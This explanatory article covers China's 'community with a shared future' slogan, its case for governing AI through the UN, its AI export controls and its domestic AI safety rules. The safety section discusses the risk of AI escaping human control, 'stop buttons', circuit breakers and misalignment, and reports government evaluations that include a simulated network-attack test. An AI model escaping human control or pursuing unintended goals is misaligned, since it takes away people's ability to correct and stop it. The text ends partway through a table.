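# "Community with a shared future for mankind" and China's case for governing AI through the United Nations

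## What does the phrase mean, and how does it become an argument for the UN?

"Community with a shared future for mankind" (人类命运共同体) is the central phrase in the foreign policy of Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012. It means that all countries share one fate and should govern their common problems together, as sovereign equals. Chinese officials have applied it to health, the oceans, nuclear security and the internet, and since 2023 to artificial intelligence. They argue that AI affects all of humanity, so every state should help govern it, and that the United Nations is the place to do so because every state has a seat there. Other governments have done much of their work on AI in smaller groups of like-minded states, or in forums where companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside officials.

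### From "common destiny" to "shared future"

The Chinese words are *renlei* (humanity), *mingyun* (fate or destiny) and *gongtongti* (community). The phrase predates Xi, although Chinese officials usually credit it to him. Stella Chen's *Community of Common Destiny for Mankind*, an article in the China Media Project's dictionary of party language, traces it to 8 November 2012, when the outgoing leader, Hu Jintao, reported to the Communist Party's 18th congress. Hu used it to urge countries to accommodate one another's legitimate concerns while pursuing their own interests. Xi took it up in a March 2013 speech at the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, and the government now dates the concept from that speech.

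According to Echowall, a site that analyses Chinese politics, the phrase had no special standing in 2013 and 2014. It spread through official media during 2015, especially around Xi's speech to the UN in New York on 28 September.

The English wording changed at about the same time. Xi's official translators used "community of common destiny" in Moscow and "community of shared future for mankind" in New York. Chen says they dropped "destiny" because it sounded inevitable to foreigners and invited the charge that China was using talk of co-prosperity to hide plans for expansion. She dates the switch to late 2015 in one passage and to about 2017 in another. The New York speech supports the earlier date, although Xinhua, the state news agency, still used "shared destiny" in *Chinese landmark concept put into UN resolution for first time* (2017). The Chinese phrase never changed, and Chen considers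 "future" a poor translation of *mingyun*. The difference matters a little for what follows because "destiny", unlike "future", suggests that countries can't choose whether to join.

Xi's best-known speech on the concept is *Work Together to Build a Community of Shared Future for Mankind* (Xi, 2017), which he gave at the UN's Geneva office on 18 January 2017. In it he described building such a community as "the call of our time". The party added the phrase to its constitution that October, and China added it to the state constitution in 2018.

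### What the concept asserts

The Chinese government explained the phrase at length in *A Global Community of Shared Future*, a white paper its State Council Information Office published on 26 September 2023. The paper starts from interdependence, describing the world's 190-plus countries as "in the same big boat" and arguing that none of them, however strong, can manage alone. It then argues that states are equals whatever their size or wealth, so international rules should be "written by all".

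Non-interference follows from that equality. The government says that China stays out of other countries' internal affairs, and it asks every state to respect the social system and path of development that others have chosen. It rejects "universal values", which it says a handful of Western countries have defined, and offers instead the "common values of humanity": peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. Western governments would recognize these values. The disagreement is over who may judge whether a government lives up to them, and the white paper leaves that to each country. Chen's main criticism starts here. She argues that the concept turns questions of individual rights into questions of peace, development and equality between states, which helps to legitimize China's record at home.

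China wants countries to make decisions through "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefits", a phrase its diplomats repeat in nearly every field. The State Council Information Office explains it as discussion by all, construction by all and benefits for all. China wants this to happen within the UN. The government recognizes only one international system, with the UN at its core, and one set of rules, which it draws from the UN Charter. It contrasts these with the "so-called rules-based order", a term Western governments favor. It denies wanting to dismantle the present system and says it aims to reform it to give developing countries a larger say.

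AI takes up little of the white paper. The government mentions the lack of sound AI governance in a list of global failures that includes the energy, food and debt crises. Later it calls for rules that protect human security and balance the interests of all countries, "especially developing ones", but it does not assign the task to any institution.

China had already applied the phrase to the internet. In December 2015, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China, Xi proposed a community of common destiny in cyberspace. He based it on "cyber sovereignty", the right of each state to regulate the internet within its own borders. In the white paper, the government presents this version as a remedy for "disorder" in cyberspace. It supports a core role for the UN, and in the next sentence notes that China has hosted the World Internet Conference and turned it into an international organization.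 China's approach to AI has the same parts: a new technology without settled rules, a shared fate, equal sovereign states, the UN at the center, and a body of China's own alongside the UN, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026.

### The phrase in UN documents

Chinese diplomats began to place the phrase in UN texts in 2017, but the first success they claimed is doubtful. Xinhua reported that on 10 February the UN's Commission for Social Development had put the concept into a resolution on Africa. The English draft, *Social dimensions of the New Partnership for Africa's Development* (UN Economic and Social Council, 2017), contains only a call "to create a shared future, based upon our common humanity". The commission approved it without a vote. The UN's meeting summary, *Concluding Session, Commission for Social Development Approves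 Resolutions Encouraging African Development* (2017), records the American delegate's reservations about the right to development and the word "equitable", but none about a shared future.

The full phrase appeared five weeks later in a draft before the UN Security Council (2017), which referred to regional cooperation around Afghanistan "to create a community of shared future for mankind". The Council, including the United States, Britain and France, adopted the text unanimously on 17 March as *Resolution 2344 (2017)*. In the same month, as Worden (2017) noted with some alarm, the slogan entered two Human Rights Council resolutions, one of them on the right to food. That autumn it reached two General Assembly drafts on weapons in space, which the state broadcaster CGTN celebrated in *UN echoes China's concept in resolutions preventing outer space arms race*.

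The consensus did not last. In March 2018 China sponsored a Human Rights Council resolution on "mutually beneficial cooperation". Metro reported that Australia, Britain, Japan and Switzerland were among the states that abstained, and that many envoys spoke against the text. When China brought a resolution on the same theme in June 2020, the Council passed it by 23 votes to 16, with 8 abstentions. India abstained, and its delegate said that phrases like "community of shared future" were not universally accepted and did not belong in resolutions, according to The Wire, an Indian news site.

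Diplomats in New York also argued that month over the phrase "shared vision for a common future" in a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary. Because of the pandemic, they were using a silence procedure, under which a text passes unless a state objects before a deadline. Australia, Britain, Canada, India, New Zealand and the United States objected. Indian officials told The Wire that political ideology had no place in a UN document. They also complained that the phrase had appeared only in the final draft, too late to negotiate. China answered that a 2019 resolution planning the anniversary already contained it. The president of the General Assembly then proposed "for the common future of present and coming generations", and the objectors accepted.

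UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, thought the whole quarrel misguided. In its *Statement in response to the UK's position on a resolution*, it pointed out that such language is far older than the Chinese party's use of it and appears in UN documents as far back as the 1987 Brundtland report on sustainable development. It added that the Charter's opening words, "We the peoples", come from the American constitution. This is a good answer to the 2020 objection, because the disputed words only loosely resembled the Chinese slogan. It is a weaker answer to objections to the space resolutions, which use the slogan itself.

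Those resolutions return every year. China's disarmament ambassador told China Daily in 2022 that nobody had dissented for the first two years, and that the separate votes on the paragraph, which began in 2019, were "political manipulation" of neutral language. India still requests such votes. On 4 November 2025, at the Assembly's disarmament committee (United Nations, *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting*, 2025), it called for votes on one paragraph in each of two Russian drafts, citing "non-consensual language". The preamble of one draft, the UN General Assembly's *No first placement of weapons in outer space*, includes the phrase "a common effort towards a community of shared future for humankind". India voted for that draft as a whole. In the other draft, the committee kept the disputed paragraph by 112 votes to 49, with 6 abstentions.

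On 1 December the full Assembly adopted the first of these texts by 123 to 52, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The 52 votes can't all be read as votes against the phrase, because France, Britain and the United States had told the committee that they objected to a proposed treaty that, in their view, neither defines a space weapon nor allows anyone to verify compliance. The votes on the paragraph alone are a better measure, but still an imperfect one, since in the committee the second draft drew 49 votes against the paragraph and 49 against the whole text.

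### A plan or a slogan?

These disputes stem from a disagreement about how far the phrase expresses a deliberate plan. The Center for Strategic Translation, which translates and annotates Chinese party texts, reads it as a plan for China to use globalization and other ties between countries "to reshape the international order in China's favor". The center cites Yang Jiechi, then the Politburo member in charge of foreign policy, who in 2018 called building the community the overall goal of China's foreign affairs work.

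The phrase can also be read as a flexible slogan that officials adapt to the occasion. The two quiet years that Echowall describes are hard to reconcile with a finished plan in 2013. By 2023 the government had versions of the community for health, nuclear security and the sea, for Africa and the Arab states, and for single countries from Laos to Cuba. A phrase used this broadly commits its users to little in any one field. Chen takes a position between the two readings, and hers is the most useful for AI. She reads the phrase as expressing long-standing principles of Chinese foreign policy (sovereignty, territorial integrity and non-interference) in a newer liberal vocabulary of common development. Those principles stay much the same from one version to the next, and the argument about AI depends on them.

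### The argument for governing AI through the UN

In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI's risks and benefits cross borders, so every country has a stake in how others develop it.
2. Every state has an equal right to develop and use AI. The white paper contains the general principle, that no country may monopolize the advantages of development. The Global AI Governance Initiative (the 2023 Initiative), which Xi announced three weeks later, applies it to AI.
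3. All states must take part in making rules that bind all of them.
4. The UN is the body in which all states sit.
5. States should therefore govern AI through the UN.

The argument is weakest where it moves from a shared fate to a particular institution. Even if every country has something to lose, it doesn't follow that every country should negotiate. If the gravest dangers come from the most advanced systems, and only a few states are home to the companies that build them, those states could agree on limits among themselves. They could probably do so faster than 193 governments could, and everyone else would be safer as a result. There is a precedent in the white paper itself, where the State Council Information Office credits China with pressing the five nuclear-weapon states to declare jointly that "a nuclear war cannot be won, and must never be fought". China sought that declaration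 from the five states with the weapons, even though the whole world has a stake in nuclear war.

A pact among the leading AI states would bind only its signatories, so it is also compatible with requiring all states to help make the rules that bind them. To exclude such a pact, China needs the stronger principle that everyone affected by a rule must have a say in it, and its reply to the case for small groups rests on that principle. The government writes that no country may run the world's affairs, decide other countries' fates or keep the gains of development to itself. It dismisses cliques that call themselves multilateral as "no more than bloc politics". It also wants the rules for new frontiers, such as the deep sea and outer space, to fully reflect developing countries' interests. Applied to AI, the argument is that a pact among the leading states would lack the consent of most of the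 people who have to live with the technology. Its members would also be tempted to write rules that protect their own lead, and excluded states would have little reason to comply.

The argument for the UN is strong on access to AI, because a small group of producers is poorly placed to decide fairly who may buy chips or share in the gains. It is less convincing when applied to urgent limits on dangerous systems, where an agreement among a few countries could come first and a wider one later.

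The UN also fits the argument less well than the fourth step suggests. The General Assembly seats every state, but its resolutions on matters like AI are recommendations. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but it has only fifteen seats, and five states, including China, hold vetoes. A treaty negotiated at the UN would bind only the states that ratify it. China's premises call for rules that all states make and all must obey, and none of these three options fully provides them.

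China's idea of representation covers only governments. It gives no separate voice to companies that build AI systems, researchers who study them, or citizens whose governments represent them poorly. Limits on dangerous AI would also mean little unless someone could check what developers do inside each country. Because the shared-future concept includes non-interference, outsiders could do so only with that country's consent.

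## What do the three AI documents say?

China has made its case for UN-centered governance of AI mainly in three documents. It issued the first alone, negotiated the second with other governments, and published the third at a conference in Shanghai. None of them binds any state. China mentions an institution to govern AI only in the first document.

### The 2023 Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, in his opening speech to the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a summit on China's overseas infrastructure program. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text that week as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Five days after the speech, China's UN ambassador sent the text to the Secretary-General "for your reference" and asked him to circulate it to the General Assembly (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent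 Representative of China*). The initiative therefore has a UN document number, but it remains a national proposal that no other state has to accept.

The document makes eleven recommendations. Many, such as those on privacy, non-discrimination, ethical review and risk-based testing, would fit into almost any government's AI principles. The more distinctive ones concern relations between states. China says that all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", have equal rights to develop and use AI. It wants suppliers of AI products to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they serve, and it opposes using AI to interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". It calls for releasing AI technology on open-source terms. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "technological monopolies and unilateral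 coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. China names no government here, but the United States had by then been restricting Chinese access to advanced AI chips for a year.

The Chinese version is narrower on this last point. China (2025) later submitted both versions to a UN commission on science and technology. In Chinese, the government opposes "maliciously" (恶意) obstructing other countries' AI development or "maliciously" cutting the supply chain. The English omits the word both times. A government that limits exports for what it considers sound security reasons could argue that the Chinese wording does not cover those limits.

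The UN comes up in the final recommendation, where China cautiously supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". In both Chinese and English, "within the United Nations framework" describes the discussions, so the institution itself could be a UN agency or a separate body. China does not specify its powers, members or budget, and the wording does not rule out an organization like WAICO. China also favors a gradual approach and decisions by consensus, which in practice would let a few determined states hold up a rule that most others wanted.

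### The 2024 resolution

The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is the only one of the three texts that needed other governments' agreement. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024. It is only a recommendation, but it carries far more political weight than a letter from an ambassador.

More than 140 countries co-sponsored the resolution, and the United States joined at the last minute, according to China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits*. Fu Cong, by then China's UN ambassador, thanked the Americans for their "positive role". He had introduced the draft on behalf of 18 other states, including Brazil, Iran, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. None of the 18 belonged to NATO or the European Union.

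Much of the wording of China's resolution came from an earlier American-led one, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The United States submitted that text with the support of more than 120 countries, including China, and the UN General Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/265 on 21 March 2024. In China's resolution the Assembly reaffirms the earlier text, repeats its decision to bridge AI divides "between and within countries", and reproduces its list of stages in an AI system's life, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". Fu called the two resolutions complementary, since the American one is more general and the Chinese one concentrates on capacity-building.

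The exclusion of military AI also comes from Resolution 78/265, which applies only to systems "in the non-military domain". China's text repeats those words and adds that it "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. In the 2023 Initiative, China had at least asked major powers to be "prudent and responsible" with AI in the military field.

China's resolution also repeats the requirement that AI systems show "full respect, promotion and protection of human rights". It leaves out the American text's strongest human rights clause, in which the Assembly called on states to stop using systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". China needed other states' consent for the resolution but not for its 2023 Initiative or 2025 Plan, neither of which uses the term "human rights". They refer instead to the "rights and interests"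 of humanity, of various groups, or of women and children.

Most of the operative paragraphs concern practical help for developing countries: training, joint laboratories, advice on national strategies, and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". That phrase means no company or government has to share its technology. The Assembly asks UN agencies to help within their existing mandates and resources, so the resolution gives them no new money. The Assembly also asks the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties developing countries face.

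The Assembly's resolution drops China's complaints about "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures". It notes with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder AI, and calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The United States could support this wording without conceding that its chip controls broke any law. But after the adoption, Fu said American sanctions did not fit the idea of an inclusive business environment and urged Washington to lift them.

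Fu described a larger role for the UN than the resolution does. China Daily reports him as saying that it highlights the UN's central role in international cooperation for inclusive and sustainable AI development. In paragraph 12, the Assembly supports "a central and coordinating role in international development cooperation" for the UN, but that paragraph is about development aid and does not mention AI. Elsewhere the Assembly recognizes that the UN system has an "important role" in AI capacity-building. On governance, it wants developing countries represented in "international processes and forums", without saying that these should belong to the UN. The resolution is good evidence that governments agree on helping poorer countries with AI, but it does not give the UN a mandate to govern the technology.

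China was bolder in the next document it wrote alone, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan of September 2024. It repeated the phrase about development cooperation accurately, but also supported risk assessment frameworks, standards and a "governance system under the framework of the U.N." It promised to hold ten AI workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025.

### The 2025 Plan

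The World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, and the high-level government meeting held with it published the third document on 26 July 2025. Its English version is the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The text uses "we" but lists no signatories. Four days later, China's UN representative brought it to the Secretary-General's attention in a letter whose Spanish version is *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (China, 2025). The plan has the same legal status as the 2023 Initiative.

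The 13 points fall into four groups. Points 1 to 3 and point 9 promote the use of AI in industry, health care, education and public services. Points 4 to 7 cover what AI needs: electricity, data centers, open-source software, good data and energy-saving designs. Points 8 and 10 cover technical standards and safety. For standards, the Plan relies on existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union. Points 11 to 13 cover international governance and capacity-building. The Plan has no budget or timetable and doesn't assign tasks to specific countries.

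Point 11 contains the best-known line, "take the U.N. as the main channel". The line appears under the heading of implementing the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that UN members adopted in September 2024. Point 11's stated purpose is to help developing countries close the digital divide, within a "multilateral global digital governance system". The Shanghai Declaration, issued a year earlier at the 2024 conference, connects the phrase more closely to AI. It is equally unclear about who "we" are, but it calls for a global mechanism for governing AI and supports "the role of the United Nations as the main channel". In both texts, "main" leaves room for other channels.

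The Plan supports the "establishment and early operation" of two UN bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly set up the following month. The Panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue gives governments a place to talk, so neither makes rules. The Plan does not include the international institution from the 2023 Initiative. In under two years, China had moved from that ambitious idea, which had no details, to supporting two modest bodies that other states were ready to create.

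Point 13 promises an "inclusive multi-stakeholder governance model", which sounds like a concession to countries that want companies and civil society involved, but its proposals are modest: companies should exchange experience, and researchers should stay in touch with officials. In the Chinese text, reproduced in Huanqiu's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), the heading is vaguer, referring to participation by many parties (多方参与). China had used the standard Chinese term for "multistakeholder" (多利益攸关方) in the 2023 Initiative.

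### Where the phrase appears

"Community with a shared future for mankind" is the central phrase of Chinese foreign policy, but it is rare in these documents. It appears once in the 2023 Initiative, in a sentence about making AI benefit humanity. Xinhua's *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development* (2023) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who described the Initiative as part of China's effort to "advance the vision of a community" of this kind. The phrase is absent from the English texts of the 2024 resolution, the 2025 Plan and Xi's July 2026 speech on AI. It is also absent from the Chinese text of the Plan, so it was not lost in translation there.

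| Text | Uses of the phrase | Related wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Initiative (October 2023) | 1 | AI governance "bears on the future of humanity"; in Chinese, on its fate (命运) |
| Shanghai Declaration (July 2024) | 0 | "the common future of mankind" |
| 2024 resolution (July 2024) | 0 | developing countries should "not be further left behind" |
| AI Capacity-Building Action Plan (September 2024) | 0 | "true multilateralism", "sovereign equality" |
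| 2025 Plan (July 2025) | 0 | "global solidarity"; in Chinese, 同球共济 |

Negotiation is a plausible explanation for the phrase's absence from the resolution. Western governments and India had objected to the phrase at the UN for years, and China wanted a text that everyone could accept. But the adopted text does not show whether China proposed the phrase and gave it up or never proposed it.

Negotiation is a less likely reason for the phrase's absence from the Plan, which the Chinese hosts published at their own conference. The idea may appear there in another form. The Chinese expression translated as "global solidarity" adapts a proverb about people who cross a river in the same boat and help one another (同舟共济), replacing "boat" with "globe". This is very close to the white paper's image of all countries "in the same big boat". The drafters may also have seen no need for a slogan in a document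 about data centers and technical standards. The texts don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that sovereignty, equality between states and a leading role for the UN can appear without the phrase, as Chen's reading would lead one to expect.

### Openness in practice

China's demand for open access to AI is partly a complaint about American export controls on chips. The complaint has substance, since the controls have helped to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), although Chinese companies have found ways to narrow the gap. China would therefore be among the main beneficiaries of the open supply chain that it says would benefit everyone.

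The best evidence for China's sincerity is the open-weight models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies have released. Anyone can download these models' trained parameters and run them on their own machines. The models have spread abroad since early 2025 because they are cheap and increasingly capable. For a university or ministry in a poor country, a free model is probably worth more than any clause in a UN resolution. However, the companies have commercial reasons for releasing the models, and the government that allows the releases can also stop them.

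Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks, under way since June 2026, in which Chinese officials have been considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models within China.

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and its science ministry then formally proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026, Announcement No. 48). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. The public could comment until 15 November, but companies had to start registering relevant transfers at once, including sales of ownership, licenses for use abroad, and cases where a foreign entity takes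 control of the technology's owner.

The draft is narrower than headlines about a Chinese "AI ban" suggested. The ministry's spokesperson explained the main distinctions in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a transcript from the state broadcaster's news service. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists further items that China would ban from export.

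| What a company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Export AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, or agents that serve defense and critical infrastructure | Prohibited |
| Install a restricted model on servers abroad | License required; automatic licensing possible on the company's own overseas cloud |
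| Release listed AI technology as open source, or run its own computing center abroad | Automatic license, granted more or less on filing |
| Offer a restricted model to foreigners through an app, a website or an API (a connection through which other software can use it) | Not covered |
| Export technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Not covered |

China's main stated reason is safety. The spokesperson warned that attackers could use automated malicious code against critical infrastructure, and that the code could endanger national and common security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it. The spokesperson said export controls would help keep AI under human control, and pointed out that other major economies restrict such exports. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026),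 the revision is routine and not directed at any specific country. State media added a motive more specific to China. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) mentions the protection of "core technologies", and analysts told Global Times that China needed to prevent their outflow. That motive better fits some of the prohibited items, such as certain AI chip designs, which have no obvious connection with malicious code.

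China's draft export controls are hard to reconcile with the 2023 Initiative, in which China called for sharing AI technology and criticized unilateral barriers. The later texts leave more room for such controls. In the 2025 Plan, China supports only the "open flow of non-sensitive technology resources", and each government can decide for itself what is sensitive. The draft also names no country and exempts what is already public, whereas the American chip controls single out China. But the justification is much the same, that some AI technology is too dangerous or too valuable to share with everyone. Because China accepts this reasoning for its own exports, it has a weaker case when it describes other countries' controls as attempts to hold back development.

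Early practice was permissive, at least for two companies. On 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account's commentary, which the Chongqing news site 上游新闻 reprinted as *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), discussed whether China was closing the door. The exemption for public technology protects only models that are already out. A future open release that contains listed technology would need a license, and an official who grants licenses automatically today could examine applications more closely later.

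The ministry also promised easier exports to members of WAICO for capacity-building, technology sharing and joint rule-making. Poorer members could benefit a good deal. Countries outside the organization would have somewhat less favorable access, although China had called for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries" in the 2023 Initiative.

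## How does China present AI safety as a shared concern, and how far does its practice match?

Chinese officials use the same word, 安全 (*anquan*), when they restrict exports, censor chatbots and warn that AI could escape human control. Translators at CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, explain that it means both "safety" (protection from accidents) and "security" (protection from deliberate harm), so English translators often have to choose between them. When Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he asked how to guarantee 安全 once algorithms take part in decisions. The official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), uses "security". Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, uses "safety" in its version, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*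 (Xi, 2026).

The word also covers the Communist Party's hold on power, so a Chinese call for "AI safety" is unclear unless it specifies the harm. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a Chinese standard for AI 安全 that took effect in November 2025. Developers must guard against 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. They must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One of the bodies behind the standard helped write a set of sample questions, some of which treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to the state. In its introduction to an earlier draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, CSET likewise concluded that the main aim was to stop AI from producing content the party finds objectionable.

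### Four kinds of risk

Chinese officials name four main kinds of harm when they address other governments.

| Risk | What they warn of | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Terrorists, extremists and organized criminals using AI | Security Council statement (2023), 2023 Initiative |
| Interference | AI used to manipulate public opinion or to meddle in another state's "social systems and social order" | 2023 Initiative |
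| Unequal access | Developing countries falling further behind; a "new historical injustice" | 2024 resolution, Xi's 2026 speech |
| Loss of control | AI that people can no longer direct or stop | Security Council statement, 2023 Initiative, Xi's 2026 speech |

Western researchers seldom use "AI safety" to mean interference or unequal access, which concern relations between states. Loss of control fits the shared-future concept most literally, because a system that nobody could stop would endanger people under every government.

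### From a "stop button" to "loss of control"

China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told a Security Council briefing on AI on 18 July 2023, three months before the 2023 Initiative, that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" (Zhang, 2023). He said the Council's discussion showed how urgently the world needed to build a community of shared future. He also accused "a certain developed country" of obstructing other countries' technology to preserve its hegemony.

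In the Initiative that October, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. Two weeks later, at a summit in Britain, China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the United States, the European Union and others. The signatories recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or not. China's participation showed that it was willing to discuss these dangers outside the UN, at a meeting that Britain had organized and for which Britain had chosen the guests.

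Human control then received less attention. The 2024 UN General Assembly resolution warned of "improper or malicious" design and use of AI but did not mention human control. Point 10 of the Chinese foreign ministry's 2025 Plan is more practical and lists risk assessments, a testing system, stricter management of riskier systems, shared information about threats, and emergency response. "Controllability" is one of the Plan's general principles, but point 10 does not discuss what to do if people lose control of a system.

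Xi returned to the subject in his 2026 speech, calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and for measures to "forestall loss of control". He also distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), roughly those that arise inside an AI system and those that follow from its use.

In the same passage Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He named no one, but Chinese officials regularly make this complaint about American chip controls. He was asking for more safety from runaway systems and less use of security, the same word in Chinese (安全), to justify trade barriers. The two requests are compatible, but each government judges for itself which security fears are genuine, as China did that October with its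 draft export controls.

### Competing readings

Specialists disagreed about the speech in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies thinks the speech contained Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in connection with AI. She adds that "controllable" (可控), a long-standing term in Chinese AI policy, can also refer to political control or a preference for domestic technology. She reads the word "inherent" as a hint of worry about flaws in model design. But she sees no clear sign that China's leaders fear misalignment as safety researchers understand it, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

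Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, notes that Xi gave safety a prominent place, whereas Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end of a speech. She links the change to China's technical progress. Officials could treat the dangers of advanced AI as distant while Chinese models lagged, but now they want foreign governments and customers to see that China shares their concerns. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, predicted more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release.

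The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superhuman AI, is more hopeful. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements as evidence that China wants to coordinate. These statements are useful because a government that has asked for talks this often would find it awkward to refuse them, but they can't show what limits China would accept. The memo quotes Xi on loss of control but omits his complaint about national security. Some of its strongest warnings come from scientists such as Zeng Yi, who told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction but was not speaking for the Chinese government.

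China can have a strategic motive for raising AI safety and still be sincerely concerned about it. Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace point out that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Chinese Communist Party's control. Because the party is so attached to control, it has its own reasons to take that danger seriously. Its requirements for Chinese developers are better evidence of how seriously it takes the danger than its speeches are.

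### Rules and institutions at home

China's binding rules are most developed on political content. A company must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China and meet the regulator's standards before legally launching it, according to the China Media Project.

The fullest official text on catastrophic risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, is only advisory. Two bodies under the same regulator issued it in September 2025, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyzes it in detail. The framework lists human control first among its principles and proposes "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. It recommends that developers keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. It also warns that criminals could use open-source models to train malicious ones, but the only remedy it proposes is better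 assessment of how flaws spread from one model to the next.

Sheehan and Singer think the framework is aimed mainly at Chinese officials and companies. The regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. Officials had also begun turning the previous version into technical standards within months of its release. This domestic focus is some evidence that the concern is sincere, since a government gains little by feigning concern to its own officials.

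By 2026, however, China's binding rules for the most advanced models were still light. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview that the rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The rules rely mainly on researchers' ethics and quick reporting to the government, according to a summary in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI.

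Two visitors to the 2026 Shanghai conference give different accounts of Chinese AI safety in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Alvin Wang Graylin found that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance and give little priority to loss of control. Several of his contacts argued that American chip controls worsen the problem, because labs short of computing power have less to spare for testing. Paul Triolo saw a "major evolution" in Chinese thinking and a growing network of capable evaluators, led by the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But the laboratory also builds its own models, and Triolo found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to other developers' models before release. Both accounts can be right if research institutes have moved faster than companies and regulators.

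The China AI Safety and Development Association represents this network abroad. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its launch in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. MIRI dates its founding to June 2025, but that is when the Singer, Elmgren and Guest study came out, so February is almost certainly right. The association brings together Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other existing institutions. It advises the government and speaks for China.

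The Chinese association is much weaker than the British institute it resembles, which had a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff or budget at the association, and it did not test models itself, although several of its members did. Its founders said the government supported it, but the formal relationship was unclear. Its name also varies with the audience, putting safety before development in English and after it in Chinese.

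### What tests of Chinese models found

In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, published ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". The ratings covered no Western company, and ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymized most of its reported results. The exercise shows that a Chinese state institute will report serious problems in Chinese models, but customers can't use anonymous results to avoid the riskiest ones.

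American and British government evaluators have published more detail. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an open-weight model released that June. Later in July, CAISI (2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Test | Chinese models | American models |
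|---|---|---|
| Attack on a simulated company network, 32 steps | Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 | The strongest reached step 28.5 on average |
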